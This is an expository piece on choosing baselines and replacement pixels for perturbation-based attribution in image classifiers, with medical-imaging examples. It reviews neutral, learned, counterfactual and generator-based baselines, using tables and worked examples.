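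The drops of 0.65, 0.24 and 0.88 are all correct. According to *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Mamalakis and colleagues advised geoscientists to choose a baseline that matches what they want to explain. Even the word "biased" is unclear without a stated aim. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls occlusion with a fixed patch unbiased when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. That standard fits the question about missing information, but even for that question, independence is enough only if the model is also linear.

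### Four requirements that conflict

Most papers on replacements list desirable properties instead of stating a question. Four properties recur: the replacement should erase the removed content and add no evidence of its own, the altered image should look natural, and the classifier's output should favor no class once the whole image has been replaced.

Blurring a tumour doesn't erase it, because a bright smudge remains in the same place. Replacing a dog with pixels from another image removes the dog but may add a cat. Filling the region with grey adds no animal, but it leaves a flat grey rectangle in the middle of a lawn, which a real photograph would not contain.

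Better software can't fully resolve the conflict between making a replacement look natural and keeping it neutral to the classifier. Natural photographs have content everywhere, so a natural-looking replacement must add content, which the classifier may treat as evidence. A replacement that provided no evidence for any class would need to have no content, and the image would then look unnatural.

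The last two requirements also need qualifying. Whether a filling looks natural to people is only a rough guide to how a network will react to it. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that networks differ in their inner logic, so a filling that looks odd to us need not cause an abnormal response in a particular network. Expecting the classifier to be undecided makes sense only when the whole image has been removed. If a photograph shows two dogs and the experimenter hides one, the classifier should stay confident.

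### Baselines that leave the model undecided

In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) define a baseline as an input for which the model's output is neutral to the person using it. If a bank refuses credit whenever the predicted risk of default exceeds 0.5, the neutral value is 0.5, and the baseline should be an input for which the model outputs 0.5.

Infinitely many inputs do that, so Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice by treating all features alike. Consider a model with a single layer, in which debt raises the risk and income lowers it. For a number $p$ between 0 and 1, the candidate baseline has the value

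$$b_j = \begin{cases} C_j^{-1}(p) & \text{if feature } j \text{ raises the output,}\\ C_j^{-1}(1-p) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $C_j^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a share $p$ of the data falls below. With $p = 0.3$, the baseline applicant has more debt than 30 per cent of applicants and more income than 70 per cent. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the predicted risk climbs from its lowest to its highest value, so it must pass 0.5 on the way. For deeper networks the method works backwards through the layers, and its cost grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

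Izzo and colleagues tested this on tables with 5 and 23 features, not on images. Their neutral baseline was the only one that made the model's confidence fall steadily to zero on both synthetic and real data as they replaced more features. Confidence had to end at zero, however, because they had chosen the baseline so that the fully replaced input gives 0.5, which favors neither class. When they retrained the model after removing the top-ranked features, the neutral baseline did best on real credit-card data, but drawing values from the dataset did best on synthetic data.

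Morasso and colleagues require a baseline that lies on the decision boundary, where two classes get equal scores, stays within the range of the data, and is as close as possible to the input. They use integrated gradients to show why lying on the boundary is not enough. They compared two baselines on the boundary for the same input. The nearby one gave only positive attributions, while the distant one gave both positive and negative ones. The straight path from the distant baseline to the input crossed the boundary again. All their data were synthetic, including the brain images.

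A neutral output does not necessarily mean that information is absent. If 5 per cent of scans show a tumour, a well-calibrated model with no information about a particular scan should give "tumour" a probability of 0.05, not 0.5. And an output of 0.5 can come from a great deal of information, such as an ambiguous spot in an otherwise clear scan, or a picture with a dog on the left and a cat on the right. Requiring the baseline to be the closest point on the decision boundary can leave even more information in place. Adversarial examples show that changes too small to see can carry an image across the boundary, so the undecided image closest to a photo of a dog may still plainly show the dog. A neutral baseline does suit the narrower question of what pushed a case over the threshold, which a loan officer may want to know.

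### Baselines that leave few patterns

Ren and colleagues look at combinations of regions instead of the output alone. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The effect that belongs to the whole combination $S$, and to no smaller part of it, is

$$U_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S').$$

A network may recognise a bird's head from the forehead, eyes and beak together. If the replacement only blurs the forehead, part of the head's effect remains and appears in the formula as a separate effect of the eyes and beak. If the replacement paints all three regions black, the black area may form a new shape that the network responds to. Ren and colleagues therefore define the best replacement as the one that leaves the fewest combinations with strong effects.

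A small example shows how a bad baseline distorts an explanation. Suppose we explain $f = w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ at the input $(3, 4)$, where $f = w$. With the baseline $(2, 3)$, the only nonzero effect is $w$, for the two features together, and each gets a Shapley value of $w/2$. With the baseline $(1, 1)$, four effects appear: $2w$ with both features removed, $-4w$ for $x_p$, $-3w$ for $x_q$ and $6w$ for the pair. The Shapley values become $-w$ for $x_p$ and $0$ for $x_q$.

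An image has far too many combinations to list, so Ren and colleagues train the baseline on a substitute: revealing a region when few others are visible should change the output as little as possible. To compare replacements, they masked random parts of 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 CIFAR-10 images. They added up the strength of all combinations, subtracted the amount found in white noise, and divided by the total for the original image. Lower is better:

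| Replacement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Among the established replacements, the mean did best on digits and worst on CIFAR-10, so a replacement that works well on one dataset may not work well on another. The learned baseline did better than all of them on both datasets, but Ren and colleagues had trained it to weaken such combinations. They acknowledge that people usually can't determine the correct baseline for real images. Their direct tests of correctness use artificial functions whose formulas determine the correct baseline. The method found about 98 per cent of the correct baseline values on functions they had generated, and 87 to 92 per cent on functions from an earlier paper.

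Their definition favours baselines that give simple explanations, but such a baseline need not represent the absence of a feature. One of their test functions has a term that is active only when $x_3 = 0$, so they count 1 as the correct baseline for $x_3$. By the same logic, if a classifier outputs "healthy" whenever it detects no tumour, the replacement that removes the evidence for "healthy" is a tumour.

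Ren and colleagues also allow a separate baseline for each image. A baseline identical to the image would then satisfy the training objective perfectly, because replacing pixels with themselves changes nothing. In one experiment, they started from an adversarial version of a digit. On one network, learning the baseline reduced its distance from the original digit from 2.33 to 0.43. The result is nearly a copy of the original digit, although it is a sensible reference for asking what the attack added.

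### One lesion, four replacements

Suppose a classifier gives a brain scan 0.95 for "tumour". The lesion is bright, and on this type of scan fluid is dark. The experimenter replaces exactly the pixels of the lesion, with these invented results:

| Replacement | What the scan now shows | What the drop asks | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | A dark hole, perhaps resembling fluid | Does the score fall if these pixels are zero? | 0.70 |
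| Dataset mean colour | A flat grey patch shaped like the lesion | Does it fall if the spot has average brightness and no texture? | 0.55 |
| Donor patch | Another patient's tissue, with a visible seam | Does it fall if the spot looks as it does in other patients? | 0.30 on average |
| Healthy tissue | This brain with no lesion at that spot | Would the model still report a tumour if none were visible here? | 0.10 |

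Replacing a lesion with healthy tissue gives the counterfactual closest to a doctor's question, but it also has a limitation. A tumour can push neighbouring tissue aside and make it swell. If the experimenter replaces only the lesion, the swelling remains, and the classifier may still predict a tumour because of it. Removing the swelling as well gives a more believable healthy brain, but the experimenter can then no longer attribute the drop in the classifier's score to the lesion alone.

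### Healthy versions of diseased scans

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue that a medical baseline should show a clinically plausible state without the disease. They call this semantic missingness and require a realistic image that stays close to the patient's own scan and for which the model's evidence for the disease is near neutral.

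The need for a meaningful counterfactual is clearest in manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus as an image. Some diseases show up there as a missing pressure wave, so the diseased area is dark and methods that use a black baseline miss it. The healthy counterpart of such an image contains the wave. *What is Missing?* (2026) reports a related problem with a toy network that responds to something being absent. A counterfactual method that swaps patches between two images highlighted a pixel that was present in the image, although the network relied on an absence.

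Geiger and colleagues generated healthy versions in two ways. A variational autoencoder compresses the scan into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier sees a healthy scan, and decodes it. A diffusion model adds noise to the scan and removes it again under the instruction "healthy", without consulting the classifier. They used the results as baselines for integrated gradients and measured the share of attribution that fell outside the area marked as diseased (lower is better):

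| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blur | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy training images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Scans of other healthy people did not help much, so the gain comes from matching the individual patient. The gain is moderate, since 60 to 85 per cent of the attribution still fell outside the marked area with the best baseline.

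The measure also favors attributions that agree with doctors, although the classifier may rely on different parts of the image. Geiger and colleagues consider the blind spot an advantage when the baseline is a healthy version of the scan, because a perfect healthy version differs from the scan only in the disease. But if the classifier relies on a printed label, as in the hospital example, and the healthy version keeps that label, the label gets no attribution. If the healthy version still scores high for disease, this suggests that the classifier is using something other than the disease.

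The conditions also conflict with each other. In a two-class network with one output, a neutral logit of zero means a probability of 0.5, but a good classifier should be confident that a healthy scan is healthy.

Geiger and colleagues also ran deletion tests, replacing pixels with the scan's mean, with the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, or with the average of all healthy training scans at that position. The results varied with the replacement, and they found no clear criterion for choosing one. They also built a reference map by removing every attribution outside the marked area. This map should have done well if the test measures medical relevance, but it was not consistently among the best. Either the classifiers use tissue outside the marked areas, or the replacements distort the scans so much that the ranking hardly matters. Geiger and colleagues say that their experiment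 can't separate these explanations, and they set the deletion tests aside. If the classifiers do use other tissue, the overlap scores that they kept penalise heat maps for correctly showing it.

### Turning a healthy scan into a diseased one

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to generators altogether, because a generated counterfactual explains one black box with another. Their method starts from a scan that the classifier calls healthy and looks for a small change that makes it say "diseased":

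1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier calls diseased.
2. Look up the pixels that ReX found responsible for that verdict, and list their values.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the position of those pixels.
4. Move each value inside the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. Continue in larger steps, and then with larger rectangles, until the verdict changes or the scan has changed too much.

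The method was tested on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin. With a tight limit on how different the image could look, the better version of the method succeeded on 85 per cent of the brain scans and 67 per cent of the skin photographs, more than either the diffusion model or the GAN. With looser limits, these two generators succeeded more often on the skin photographs by changing much more of the image. The diffusion model sometimes produced what looked like another patient's sample. The GAN turned different inputs into very similar outputs, a sign that it had learned one stock transformation.

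The comparison favours a method designed to make small changes. A small change that flips the classification may also have nothing to do with disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they aim to audit the model, and an absurd change that flips the classification reveals a fault. Their method therefore shows how the classification responds to changed pixel values, not what it would be if the patient really had a tumour. It also still requires choosing a replacement, because ReX finds the responsible pixels by replacing others with a fixed value, typically zero.

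### The generator's idea of absence

Generated counterfactuals are also spreading outside medicine. *What Do They See?* (2026) studies models that drive cars from camera images. For each object in a road scene, it uses photorealistic inpainting to make an image with only that object removed. The paper argues that because these images stay close to the model's usual input, a change in the output is a response to the missing object rather than to a rendering fault.

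That conclusion needs more support. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes objects to study how vision-language models describe pictures, names two other possible causes. The generator fills the gap with whatever its training makes likely, and it may alter things outside the gap, perhaps more so when the object is large. The paper repeated its test with a second generator on 1,306 altered scenes, and the main findings held, with the models still relying more than people did on an object's size and central position. This makes a quirk of one generator an unlikely cause, but two generators trained on similar photographs can share a bias, such as filling a gap at the kerb with a parked car.

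Whenever a generator $G$ fills in the removed pixels, the experiment measures $f(G(x_S))$, so the attribution describes the classifier and the generator together. In an example from Picard and colleagues, two explanation methods got identical deletion scores because the diffusion model rebuilt an image with the same content both times.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes methods that confine the edit to a chosen region. Pasting the original pixels back outside the region would have the same effect. Confining the edit makes it clear which pixels caused the drop in the classifier's score, but removing a dog this way leaves its shadow on the lawn. An experimenter who allows wider edits can measure how much of the drop comes from the generator itself by running the image through it without removing anything.

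Most generators look for the smallest realistic change that flips the decision. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) also criticise this preference for realism. They argue that a rough picture that exposes the feature a classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't, and that the smallest change may exploit a local irregularity in the classifier. Their method therefore searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier, checks the result on the original classifier, and then looks for further counterfactuals that change something else. For a photograph labelled "blond", darkening the hair and adding a beard may each flip the decision, so someone who saw only the darker hair would miss the dependence on beards.

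### Several replacements side by side

If no replacement satisfies every requirement, one can report several. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give this a strict form. A set of kept pixels $S$ explains the class only if the classifier gives the same class for every replacement on a list $K$:

$$\text{class}(x_S, r_{\bar S}) = \text{class}(x) \quad \text{for all } r \in K.$$

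If a set of pixels preserves the class under every replacement in a list, it also does so under any shorter list drawn from it, so adding replacements can't make the smallest explanation smaller. If the list contained every possible image, almost nothing short of the whole photograph might pass. Chanchal and colleagues ran a less demanding version of the test with plain backgrounds and found no fill value that was consistently best for a dataset or a model. Kelly and Chockler see no natural way to extend the opposite test, in which hiding the pixels must change the class, to several replacements, and they use only zero in their own experiments.

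They also report the class the network predicts after the removal, which is worth including with any drop in score. When they hid the decisive pixels, the prediction changed from a ladybird to a "leaf beetle" and from a colobus monkey to a "guenon", another monkey. These predictions suggest that the network lost the details that separate similar animals. A prediction of "jigsaw puzzle" would suggest that the network was responding to the replacement pixels.

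In the lesion example, the four drops are 0.25, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.85. All are clearly positive, so the model's response to the lesion does not depend on one colour or one generator. Their average, about 0.54, is not an answer to any of the four questions in the table and should not replace the separate figures. By contrast, a large drop with black and almost none with healthy tissue would suggest that the model reacts to the black patch itself. The opposite pattern could mean that the region was already dark.

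Agreement between replacements is stronger evidence when they can fail in different ways. Black, white and grey all leave a flat patch with a sharp outline, so agreement among them adds little to the result from any one of them. Agreement between grey and an inpainter is stronger evidence, because grey adds an unnatural patch and the inpainter tends to restore what was there. But all four replacements in the lesion example leave the swelling in place, so the score of a classifier that relies on the swelling could drop only slightly each time, even though the classifier had in effect detected the tumour.
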